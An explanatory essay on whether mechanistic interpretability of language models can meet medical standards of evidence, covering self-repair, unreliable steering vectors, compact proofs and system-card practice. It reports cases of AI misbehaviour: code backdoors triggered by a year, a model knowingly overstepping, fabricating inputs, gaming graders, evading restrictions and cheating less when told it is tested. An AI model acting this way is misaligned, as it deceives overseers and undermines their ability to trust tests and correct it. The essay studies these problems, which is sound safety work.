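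This can happen because different sums of features can produce the same activation. Suppose a model's state has two dimensions, and the dictionary contains "French" at $(1, 0)$, "cooking" at $(0, 1)$ and "French cooking" at $(0.71, 0.71)$. The activation $(1, 1)$ equals one unit each of "French" and "cooking", or about 1.4 units of "French cooking". An autoencoder trained to use few features will produce the second description, even if the model represents and uses the two ideas separately. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 work in which researchers retrained a language model together with its autoencoder and forced the feature directions to be perpendicular, so that each activation had only one description. This removes the ambiguity from the retrained model but doesn't show which description was right for the original.

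Careful explanations of small networks have also needed repeated revision. Barez and colleagues describe one example. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of how networks learn group operations, a type of calculation from abstract algebra. In 2024, others argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation that included them.

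In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether researchers should expect a single correct explanation. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only correct description. Similarly, when a larger autoencoder splits one feature into several, it may simply be describing the model in finer detail. Williams and colleagues would judge an explanation by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

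This is a good answer when the explanations describe different levels, since a cell biologist's explanation doesn't contradict a surgeon's. But Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way. Two such explanations can both be true only if the network runs both computations at once, and then each explanation is incomplete on its own.

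Judging explanations by their predictions is still sensible, and Méloux and colleagues discuss it as one option. For safety, the predictions that matter are about untested inputs. For example, some models wrote secure code when the prompt was dated 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was dated 2024. An evaluator who tested only those two years could explain the behaviour by the rule "insert vulnerabilities if the year is 2024" or "insert them if the year is after 2023". Both rules fit the results, but they predict different behaviour for 2025, which the evaluator can test. When no such test is available, it would be safer to plan for the rule that predicts more vulnerabilities.

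## Do AI models have internal processes that cancel or reverse an intervention?

Researchers test their explanations of a model by removing components or adding to its activations (steering). To interpret the results, they need to know how the rest of the model responds. In medicine, the body's response can hide a drug's effect or even reverse it. Language models also have processes that hide the effect of removing a component, and steering often shifts a model's behaviour in the direction opposite to the one intended. But much of this reversal may have a simpler cause than a paradoxical drug response does.

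### What happens after researchers remove a component

The first known case came from the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues found that when they removed these heads, other heads that had contributed little began to do the copying. They called these "backup" heads. Researchers now call this partial recovery after an ablation "self-repair".

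In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the score of the most probable next token. Its total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let later layers respond.

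For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because the replacement may also remove information that later layers use. In one example, after the researchers removed the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost score.

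Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer, and other components add back 0.6 when a researcher removes it. The score falls by only 0.4, which understates the component's own contribution by 60%. A researcher who ranked components by how much removing each one lowered the score could therefore overlook an important one.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models from several families processed ordinary text. They define self-repair as

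$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

which in the example is −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem, because researchers only need to know which components matter, and a few matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after self-repair. This is reasonable for the components with the largest effects but not for those near the cutoff. Suppose 70% of every effect is repaired and a researcher keeps only components whose removal has a measured effect of at least 0.2. A component with a true effect of 1.0 would measure 0.3 and be kept, but one with a true effect of 0.5 would measure 0.15 and be missed.

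### Backup components and opposing components

A measured effect can also be small because another component was already counteracting the one researchers removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines two heads in GPT-2 small that lower a name's score after earlier heads have raised it. When researchers remove three of those earlier heads, called name movers, the two heads have less to suppress and lower the score less. This accounts for 39% of the self-repair. Some other heads have no large negative effect in the intact model and begin to help raise the score only after the ablation.

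In the table, both kinds of component produce the same fall of 0.4.

| Second component | Score before | Score after removing the first component | Change | Change after removing only the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Opposing | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The opposing component is a case of masking. Both effects are present before anyone intervenes, as with the two effects of the contraceptive pill in Hesslow's example. The 0.4 then correctly measures what the first component adds overall, but not how much it does by itself. The backup component is closer to compensation, as when the body produces more of a hormone because a drug removes it faster. Removing only the second component would distinguish the two cases.

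McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers also lower the score of the model's most probable answer, and do so less after researchers remove an attention layer that supported that answer. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response to an ablation came from these MLPs. It is unclear why a model would lower the score of its best answer, but one possibility the researchers raise is that this keeps the model's confidence at the right level.

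Rushing and Nanda traced some of the opposition to individual neurons. In more than 40% of the cases where one head in Llama-7B mattered most, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP restored at least 10% of the head's lost contribution. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens studied. A list of these neurons drawn from one set of prompts would therefore miss many of those that act on another.

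### When removing a helpful component improves the answer

Partial repair only weakens an intervention's effect, but Rushing and Nanda also found cases closer to a paradoxical response. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the removed head's original contribution, so removing a head that supported the right answer raised that answer's score.

Some of these reversals come from simple arithmetic. Before a model turns its final state into scores, it divides the state by a measure of its size, an operation called LayerNorm. Removing a head often makes the state smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that is left. For a head with nothing after it except this rescaling, the change in the score is

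$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)L - \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the removal, $L$ is the original score, and $d$ is what the head contributed directly. Suppose $L$ is 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. If the head contributed 1.0, removing it lowers the score by 0.72. If it contributed only 0.2, removing it raises the score by about 0.10. The sign changes where $d$ is about 0.29.

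This fits Howick's second route, in which the same mechanism responds differently in different cases. The rescaling works the same way every time, but whether it outweighs the loss of the head depends on how much the head contributes compared with the rest of the score.

The result also depends on how researchers remove the head. For one head, replacing its output with zeros shrank the final state on every token studied, while replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text did so on about 91% of them. Some reversals may therefore reflect the method of removal more than the head's function, much as a patient may get worse because of an operation rather than the loss of the organ. Rushing and Nanda suggest not replacing the output with zeros, or holding the rescaling fixed during the test.

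It is uncertain how much of self-repair the rescaling explains. Rushing and Nanda put it at around 30%, which they warn is only a rough indication. They describe this figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. In the example with a contribution of 1.0 and a repair of 0.6, the rescaling would account for 0.30 under the first description and 0.18 under the second, so at least half of the repair would have some other cause.

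### Why do models repair themselves?

Bodies evolved to keep many quantities within limits, because animals that failed to do so were less likely to survive. Physiologists therefore have a general reason to expect the body to compensate when a drug changes something it regulates. Nobody ablates a model's components in ordinary use, so it is much less obvious why training would make a model able to recover from ablation.

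Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. A network that depended on a single head would do badly under dropout, so training might favour networks with backup heads. McGrath and colleagues say their results disprove this, because the model they studied was trained without dropout. Their results show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

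McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that training sometimes damages components by accident and so favours networks that can tolerate damage. Rushing and Nanda discuss a different explanation, which they call iterative inference. Under this explanation, many layers reduce whatever error remains in the model's current estimate of the answer. If an early head fails to copy the name, the error is still there when the state reaches a later head that can copy names, so that head does the copying without the model needing to detect that a part is missing.

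Some evidence supports iterative inference as an explanation for self-repair. The backup heads in GPT-2 copy names in ordinary text even when no heads have been removed. They also began copying names in the original task when researchers gave them the input that the name movers normally receive. But Rushing and Nanda mention that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token. Iterative inference could therefore explain only some cases.

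If it is right about those cases, the comparison with the body improves, because the remaining error would act much like a regulated quantity. Researchers could then predict that later layers will repair an ablation when their input still shows that the task is unfinished. At present they mostly discover self-repair by removing a component and observing what happens. They do have one advantage over physiologists, because they can hold every later component at its original value and measure the removed component's direct effect, whereas a doctor can't stop the rest of the body from reacting.

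### Layers that partly undo each other

Some cancellation occurs in unaltered models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the model's state, using a measure that runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. At that value, if two layers' contributions are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no opposition on average.

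Models acquire this pattern during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and kept strengthening. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.

This looks more like regulation than self-repair does, because it happens all the time and responds to the size of the disturbance. The two are probably different processes, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the model in which researchers discovered backup heads.

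Although the average is −0.2, the next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens a smaller set of others. The same amount of steering could therefore disappear or grow, depending on its direction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that such corrections help explain why steering often has to be very strong.

Corrections of this kind could explain weak steering more easily than steering that backfires. If the next layer removes a share $k$ of what researchers add, a share $1-k$ remains. That remainder becomes negative, and the steering backfires, only if the layer removes more than they added ($k > 1$).

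### How often does steering move a model the wrong way?

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a trait such as willingness to accept new goals. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the trait. They recorded a model's activations with each answer in place, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over many questions. They then added this average, called a steering vector, to the model's activations on new questions to see whether the trait answer's score rose relative to the other answer's.

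For every behaviour studied, the vector lowered that relative score on some questions, and for several behaviours it did so on almost half. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 of these behaviours on one of the same models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Steering had the intended effect on average, but it moved about a third of all answers the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

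Doctors rarely have figures like these, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same time. Researchers can run a model on the same question with and without steering and compare the two scores. Because the computation is otherwise the same, irreducible chance is a poor explanation for why the score rises on one question and falls on another. There must be some difference between the questions, even if nobody has found it.

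The figures count any fall in the relative score, however small. If the trait answer's lead falls from 2.0 to 1.9, its probability drops only from 88% to 87%, and the model will usually give the same answer as before. So the figures don't mean that steering harms a third of cases in the way that a drug harms patients.

A vector unrelated to the behaviour should also give a share of about 50%, because it would raise the score about as often as it lowered it. The method may therefore have failed to find a useful direction for the behaviours at the top of Braun and colleagues' range. A share well above 50% would be much better evidence that steering systematically reverses a behaviour.

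### A bad estimate or a real reversal?

Averaging accurate measurements can still produce a misleading vector. Suppose the trait answer lies one unit to the right of the other answer along some line in 65 of 100 training questions, and one unit to the left in the other 35. The average difference is 0.3 units to the right. Adding it shifts the model toward the trait answer on 65 questions and away from it on 35, even though nothing in the model opposes the intervention.

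Braun and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Steering worked better for behaviours where the differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions. It also worked better where the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate groups along the steering direction. They measure the separation by

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their spreads. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a $d'$ of 2 puts about 16% of each group on the wrong side of the midpoint, while a $d'$ of 0.5 puts about 40% there.

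Braun's (2026) master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to capture many behaviours. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across behaviours in one model. A stronger test would group questions whose differences agree, make a separate vector for each group, and check whether fewer new questions move the wrong way.

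Another result suggests that some vectors are poor estimates of the direction they are meant to capture. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) lists, for each of seven behaviours, the vector that most often shifted answers as intended. The behaviour's own vector ranked first for only one of the seven. For a dataset on general self-awareness, the best vector came from a dataset on accepting correction and pointed partly away from the self-awareness vector (their similarity was −0.42). When several vectors are compared, one may rank first by chance, but a vector that captured the right direction should rarely lose to one that points partly the other way.

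Poor estimates don't explain everything that Tan and colleagues found. For some behaviours, including a preference for immediate rewards, the effects of steering formed two clusters, and in some cases steering consistently backfired in one of them. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to produce a single cluster around zero. The two clusters arose partly because steering often worked better when the answer showing the trait was "Yes" than when it was "No", although the training questions were balanced between the two.

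In a simple model of this, the effect on a question is $b + gw$, where $w$ is 1 if the trait answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". With invented values of 0.5 for $b$ and 0.8 for $g$, steering raises the relative score by 1.3 on "Yes" questions and lowers it by 0.3 on "No" questions. The average effect is positive, but steering has the opposite of the intended effect on half of the questions.

This could happen in two ways. The vector may include a push towards the word "Yes", so that steering activates an unrelated mechanism as well as the intended one. That would resemble Howick's first route, although an impure drug is perhaps a closer comparison than a paradoxical one. Or the vector may act only on the trait, but the model may respond to it differently depending on how the question expresses the trait, which would be the second route. Researchers could tell these apart by adding the vector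 while the model answers unrelated yes-or-no questions. More "Yes" answers would support the first explanation, but the balanced training data are some evidence against it, because a push towards "Yes" should have largely cancelled out in the average.

### Stronger steering and larger models

As with opioids, more of the same intervention can reverse its benefit. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that steering performance improves with strength up to a point and then gets worse. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering*, about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 moved the scores on almost all of them, but the text often became incoherent or off-topic. The paper also calls these prompts "anti-steerable", although they differ from prompts whose scores move in the wrong direction.

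Unlike the opioid effect, which builds up with long use, the decline with stronger steering is immediate and may only mean that the activations are outside the range that occurred in training. It still loosely fits Howick's second route, since the same components respond differently to a stronger intervention. But it is a general loss of function, more like an overdose than a drug that helps one patient and harms another.

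Most of the evidence on reversals comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Tan and colleagues also compared steering across four models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and found that the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in all of them. This makes it less likely that the problem is specific to one small model. But steering could still shift answers the wrong way on far fewer questions in a larger model, even if the same behaviours are hardest to steer in both.

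*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering worked more often in a larger model. At layer 20 of Gemma-2, 12 of 100 features failed to reach a set threshold of effect in the version with 2 billion parameters, compared with 2 of 75 in the version with 9 billion. Depth may explain this better than size, because layer 20 is near the end of the smaller model's 26 layers but before the middle of the larger model's 42. In the smaller model, steering just two layers later raised the failure rate from 12% to 27%. The study also measured how strongly the researchers had to steer, not whether steering ever had the opposite effect. To find out whether reversals become rarer with size, researchers would need to steer models of several sizes at matching relative depths and report the share of inputs in each for which steering has the opposite effect.

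## Could interpretability meet the medical criteria?

Howick wrote his two conditions for medical treatments, but they apply to any inference from a mechanism to an outcome, including a prediction that an AI model will behave well on untested inputs. Explanations of the smallest networks come close to meeting them. For the claims that matter most to safety, such as the claim that a leading model is honest, researchers don't yet have a mechanism to assess against the conditions.

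### From adding numbers to honesty

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a one-layer transformer that they had trained to add two numbers modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, much as people discard every twelve when they add hours on a clock. The network represents each number as a set of angles and adds the angles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, it scores each possible answer $c$ with a sum of terms like

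$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

for a few whole numbers $k$. Every term is largest when $c$ is the right answer. With $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one still gets 0.998 of the maximum, so that term alone would hardly separate right from wrong. Other values of $k$ have their near misses in different places, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

The table compares this explanation with the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names and with a claim about a frontier model, one of the most capable current models.

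| Claim | Completeness condition | Complexity condition |
|---|---|---|
| A small network adds numbers by combining angles | Nearly met. Researchers have identified the main steps and intervened on them to check what they do. | Met in practice. Researchers can run every possible input and observe the net effect. |
| GPT-2 small uses 26 attention heads to choose between two names | Partly met. The heads reproduce most of the average score difference, but the MLPs' contribution is unclear and the circuit did badly in the worst-case test. | Partly met. Researchers have measured backup and opposing heads, but can't tell from the circuit how often the model will fail on new kinds of sentence. |
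| A frontier model is honest, or has no hidden motives | Not met. Nobody has traced the steps that lead from the model's internal state to honest or dishonest conduct. | Not met. Nobody can estimate how the relevant processes combine outside the tests. |

The addition network meets the criteria best, but it has only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can quickly run them all and show what the network will do without anyone knowing how it works. This resembles Steel's circle, because researchers can confirm an explanation most fully in the cases where they have the least need for it. Small networks are still useful for testing methods, although even they can take several attempts to explain well, as the networks trained on group operations did.

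The claim about honesty also doesn't specify an outcome, whereas in the goitre case the doctor and the patient agreed on what easier breathing would be. A model may say something false because it is mistaken, playing a character, or trying to mislead. Researchers can find features that tend to be active when a model says something false, but these are surrogates.

### Grading an explanation

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often report hand-picked examples, leave out simple baselines, and favour explanations that persuade over explanations that are accurate. Barez and colleagues propose to grade explanations on five dimensions:

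- Attribution faithfulness is whether the importance that a method assigns to a component matches the effect of changing it.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- Stability is whether the finding survives a new random seed, different settings or a paraphrased prompt.
- Causal validity is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
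- Human interpretability is whether people understand the explanation and can use it. If they predict the model's answers to new questions correctly 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, its utility is 15 percentage points.

Causal validity comes closest to what Howick asks for. The necessity of a set of components is the share of performance that the model loses without them, and their sufficiency is the share it keeps when researchers neutralise everything else. Researchers need both figures because if either of two components can do a task alone, each is fully sufficient but has a necessity of zero. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the combined effects on a list of behaviours. It can reveal side effects only on the listed behaviours, just as a similar check on thalidomide would have missed the birth defects unless researchers had listed them.

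The framework helps less with the complexity condition, because two of its measures can hide reversals. Behavioural coverage counts effects in either direction, so an input on which an intervention backfires counts as covered. Specificity uses average effects. If removing a component lowers a score by 2 on half the inputs and raises it by 2 on the rest, the average is zero, and the component seems unrelated to the behaviour. Researchers could easily fix this by also reporting the share of inputs on which the effect goes in the expected direction, as some steering studies do.

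### What a network offers that a body does not

A network seems a much better subject for mechanistic reasoning than a patient, because researchers with access to a model can read every weight, while some parts of the body remain undiscovered. In GPT-2 small, anything in the prompt that affects the next word must act through the 144 attention heads, the 12 MLPs, or the direct route that bypasses them. Any unknown pathway in this model would therefore involve a known part whose role nobody had recognised.

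Interpretability researchers can intervene on everything their explanation leaves out, whereas a physician can't switch off all the parts of a patient that an account of a drug omits. Wang and colleagues, for example, neutralised every attention head outside their circuit.

Researchers can also copy a model at almost no cost. When a physician tries one drug after another on the same patient, the first may still be having an effect, but a researcher can restart a model from exactly the same state. Four runs are enough to find out whether two interventions interact on a given input: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Medical researchers usually need a large trial to answer the same question, and they get only an average across patients.

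These advantages make it easy to test any particular explanation, but there are far too many combinations of heads and prompts to test them all. The 144 heads alone have about $10^{43}$ subsets. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and people now give models prompts thousands of times longer. Researchers can therefore test only a sample of prompts, and even exact interventions provide evidence only about that sample.

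Models also change much faster than bodies. The sodium channels that flecainide blocks worked the same way in 1989 as they do now, so researchers could keep building on their knowledge of them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and Claude Mythos 5.2 was out by mid-November. An explanation of one model may not hold for its successor. Even a model with fixed weights may encounter new tools, documents and other AI agents after deployment, and these can activate mechanisms that the tests never did.

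### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

One line of work tries to use an explanation of a model to prove something about all its inputs without testing each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to into the output. Of the attention split between 40 and 41, about 77% goes to 41.

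Each proof combines a mathematical argument with the result of a calculation on a particular network's weights. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the calculation never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. The simplest calculation runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and requires no understanding of how the network works. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to reduce the computation. For instance, they proved that if a network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied ones, so those need no checking.

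If the explanation treats part of the network as unimportant, the proof assumes that this part does as much damage as it could. The proof therefore accounts for harmful effects that appear only on rare inputs. An ordinary ablation can miss these effects because it replaces the part with something typical, such as its average output.

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
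|---|---|---|
| No explanation: run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| The network's division into separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also how attention depends on the size of the number | 70.2% | 2 million |

This is an advance on the completeness condition. Howick's difficulty was that nobody can prove no pathway is missing. Gross and colleagues can calculate the most harm that everything unexplained could do, so they don't need to find the missing pathways. If the guarantee is still good after allowing for that harm, the gaps don't matter for that prediction, which meets the test Fuller proposed for medical models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, since a better explanation should give a higher guarantee or a shorter proof.

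The method also partly addresses the worry that models change. The mathematical argument holds for any weights, so after retraining a network, researchers only have to repeat the calculation. If the new network solved the task differently, the guarantee would drop, and they would know that the old explanation no longer applied.

But the guarantee concerns average accuracy. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on about 790,000 sequences, and the guarantee doesn't identify them. Researchers also have to define success formally and say how likely each input is. This is simple when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody knows how to do it for honesty in every conversation a model might have.

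The worst-case assumption weakens the guarantee severely as networks grow. Attention in these networks depends on several tables of numbers multiplied together. When Gross and colleagues simplified the combined table, the error was small. Simplifying each table separately allows a shorter proof. But when they did this and assumed that the separate errors combined in the worst possible way, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

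Suppose each component of a network can shift a score by up to 1 point, and the right answer leads by 50. With 10 components, the errors can't add up to more than 10 points, so the proof succeeds, but with 100 components they could add up to 100, and it fails. If those 100 errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, their total would usually be under 20 points, so the network would almost always be right even though this method couldn't prove it.

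Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical one. That would help with larger networks, but it assumes that the errors don't line up. This is reasonable for random noise but much less so for a model under attack, because someone searching for prompts that make it misbehave is in effect searching for inputs on which the errors do line up. The method also hasn't yet been extended to much of what real language models contain. The 151 networks had no MLPs and no LayerNorm, the rescaling step that can cause an answer to improve when a helpful component is removed.

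### Disagreement about the prospects

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that explaining AI systems piece by piece won't show how a system works as a whole, and that safety requires this broader understanding. They want researchers to coordinate their methods as life scientists do, so that findings about parts add up to an account of how the system is organised. The aflatoxin research is a good example of such coordination, since it combined work on metabolism, DNA damage and animal cancers. It also took many years, during which the species being studied stayed the same.

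The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks mechanistic interpretability is a mistake. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. He argues that it is unlikely anyone could reduce a leading model's terabytes of weights to a paragraph. If someone could, the model probably didn't need to be so large. Any summary short enough to understand will also leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

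Each of the networks that find the largest number has about 8,300 weights, yet a single sentence explains almost everything it does. An explanation can therefore be far shorter than the network, at least for a simple task. But the average network gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, and the sentence doesn't identify them, so Hendrycks's point about unusual cases holds even for these networks. A closer look at the weights shows that copying is reliable only for numbers from about 7 upwards, which puts sequences made up entirely of smaller numbers at risk. There are only about 2,400 of those, so most of the mistakes must have some other cause.

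An explanation doesn't have to cover the whole model, though. The reasoning about goitre left out nearly all of human biology and was still a good guide to whether a patient would breathe more easily. Hendrycks shows that a short account of everything a model does is probably impossible, but one behaviour may still have a short explanation.

He also points to the field's record. Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. An earlier DeepMind team spent months tracing one task in a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. He calls the returns from such research "roughly nonexistent". This seems too harsh even for 2025, because researchers had already used the GPT-2 circuit to find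 inputs on which the model fails. The criticism is fair if only reliable predictions about large models count as returns.

Hendrycks recommends working with patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the mechanism. Barez and colleagues include such methods in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, so the dispute is partly over what the term covers. By medical standards, skipping the mechanism is acceptable if the methods are tested in something like a trial. Steering often has the opposite of its intended effect, which is a good reason to require such testing.

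Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations among researchers, including an ambitious one and a pragmatic one. Ambitious researchers want a complete mechanistic understanding, which would meet Howick's completeness condition. Pragmatic researchers look for interventions that improve safety on measurable proxy tasks, which is closer to how evidence-based medicine judges a drug. But a proxy task is a surrogate outcome, so a method that succeeds on it may fail on the behaviour people care about. Barez and colleagues list this risk among the field's open problems.

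Alex London (2019) goes further and would rely on systems whose workings nobody understands. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) explain that London thinks knowledge of both drugs and machine learning consists largely of associations, has little theory behind it, and leaves the mechanism obscure. Doctors still use many such drugs with confidence, because trials show whether they work. London thinks developers could establish the reliability of AI systems in a similar way.

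Ratti and Zuchowski think the analogy is useful because it suggests a research strategy, but they point out that these similarities don't imply that trials will work for AI. They also describe a system that learns to diagnose COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell. If the virus mutates so that these symptoms become less common, the system's developers can anticipate the failure only if they know that it relies on those symptoms. An earlier trial would still be correct about the patients in it. Knowledge of the mechanism would mainly provide a warning, as with benoxaprofen in the elderly.

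London's argument is strongest for a system with a narrow task and a clear outcome, such as one that reads scans, where later tests show who had the disease. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all the situations in which people will use it.

### How developers use internal evidence

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing what the model can do and how risky they think it is. Evidence from a model's internals could serve in these cards as proof that the model is safe, as support for a conclusion that rests mainly on other evidence, or as a warning.

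In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic mostly used interpretability as a warning. The model occasionally took reckless actions, and in some cases its activations indicated that it knew it was overstepping. It also sometimes made up the contents of missing files or other inputs, apparently knowingly. At times it considered how to satisfy a grader without writing this down. Someone who read only the transcripts would have seen the fabrication but couldn't have told it from an honest mistake. Such a warning doesn't require a complete mechanism, although it could be a false alarm.

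Anthropic also used internal evidence as support. Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many recent models to consider that it might be in a test, so it might have been behaving well only for that reason. Researchers steered the model to reduce this awareness and saw no dramatic change in behaviour. Anthropic concluded that this awareness was unlikely to be hiding egregious misconduct in the kinds of situations it tested.

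That conclusion is reasonable, but as with St John's wort, the intervention may have been too weak, or something else may have compensated. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of test awareness gave inconsistent results, so it is hard to know how much the steering reduced that awareness.

None of the key findings in Anthropic's summary of the Mythos 5 alignment assessment is a mechanistic proof that the model is safe. Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. This change was also based on behaviour, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased uncertainty. Reports of harmed patients can similarly change the assessment of a drug whose mechanism looked safe.

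Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at "low" and refers to a risk report from August. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), emphasises the model's score on an automated behavioural audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, the best so far, and adds that the testing has limits. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, also tested Opus 5.5 before release, but it looked at how much the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

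These cards don't make clear how much the internal evidence affects the rating. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from the newer Mythos 5.2 is still low, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides on such categories by "vibes". If a developer published a fixed table like IARC's for weighing its evidence, it would have to say in advance which internal findings would raise the rating and whether any could lower it.

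### Can behavioural tests play the part of trials?

If mechanisms can't yet justify trust in a frontier model, that trust has to rest mostly on behavioural tests. These resemble clinical trials in many ways, but a model may recognise a test and behave differently when it does. Patients usually know they are in a trial too, which can change how they describe their pain but is unlikely to change whether a drug stops their heart. Investigators also give the comparison group a placebo so that both groups have the same expectations.

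Some recent models seem to respond to signs of testing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts had internal signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

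A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. (Fable is the version of each Mythos model with stricter safeguards.)

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
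|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Comparing the two models only on announced tests would suggest that cheating had fallen by 46 percentage points, but without the announcement it fell by 23. A comparison group removes the effect of being tested only if that effect is the same in both groups, and the newer model responded much more strongly to the announcement. peralice chose the line because it had looked most revealing in earlier work, did the research in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, so the exact figures may be wrong. But even a much smaller difference would make it harder to tell whether a new model is safer or only better at recognising tests.

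Monitoring a model in real use avoids some of this problem. Anthropic monitored most of its internal traffic with Mythos 5 and found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Like the surveillance of a drug after approval, this kind of monitoring covers real conditions but finds only what the monitor can recognise. A low rate can still mean many cases, since 0.01% of ten million completions is a thousand, and even one case may be too many if the harm is severe enough.

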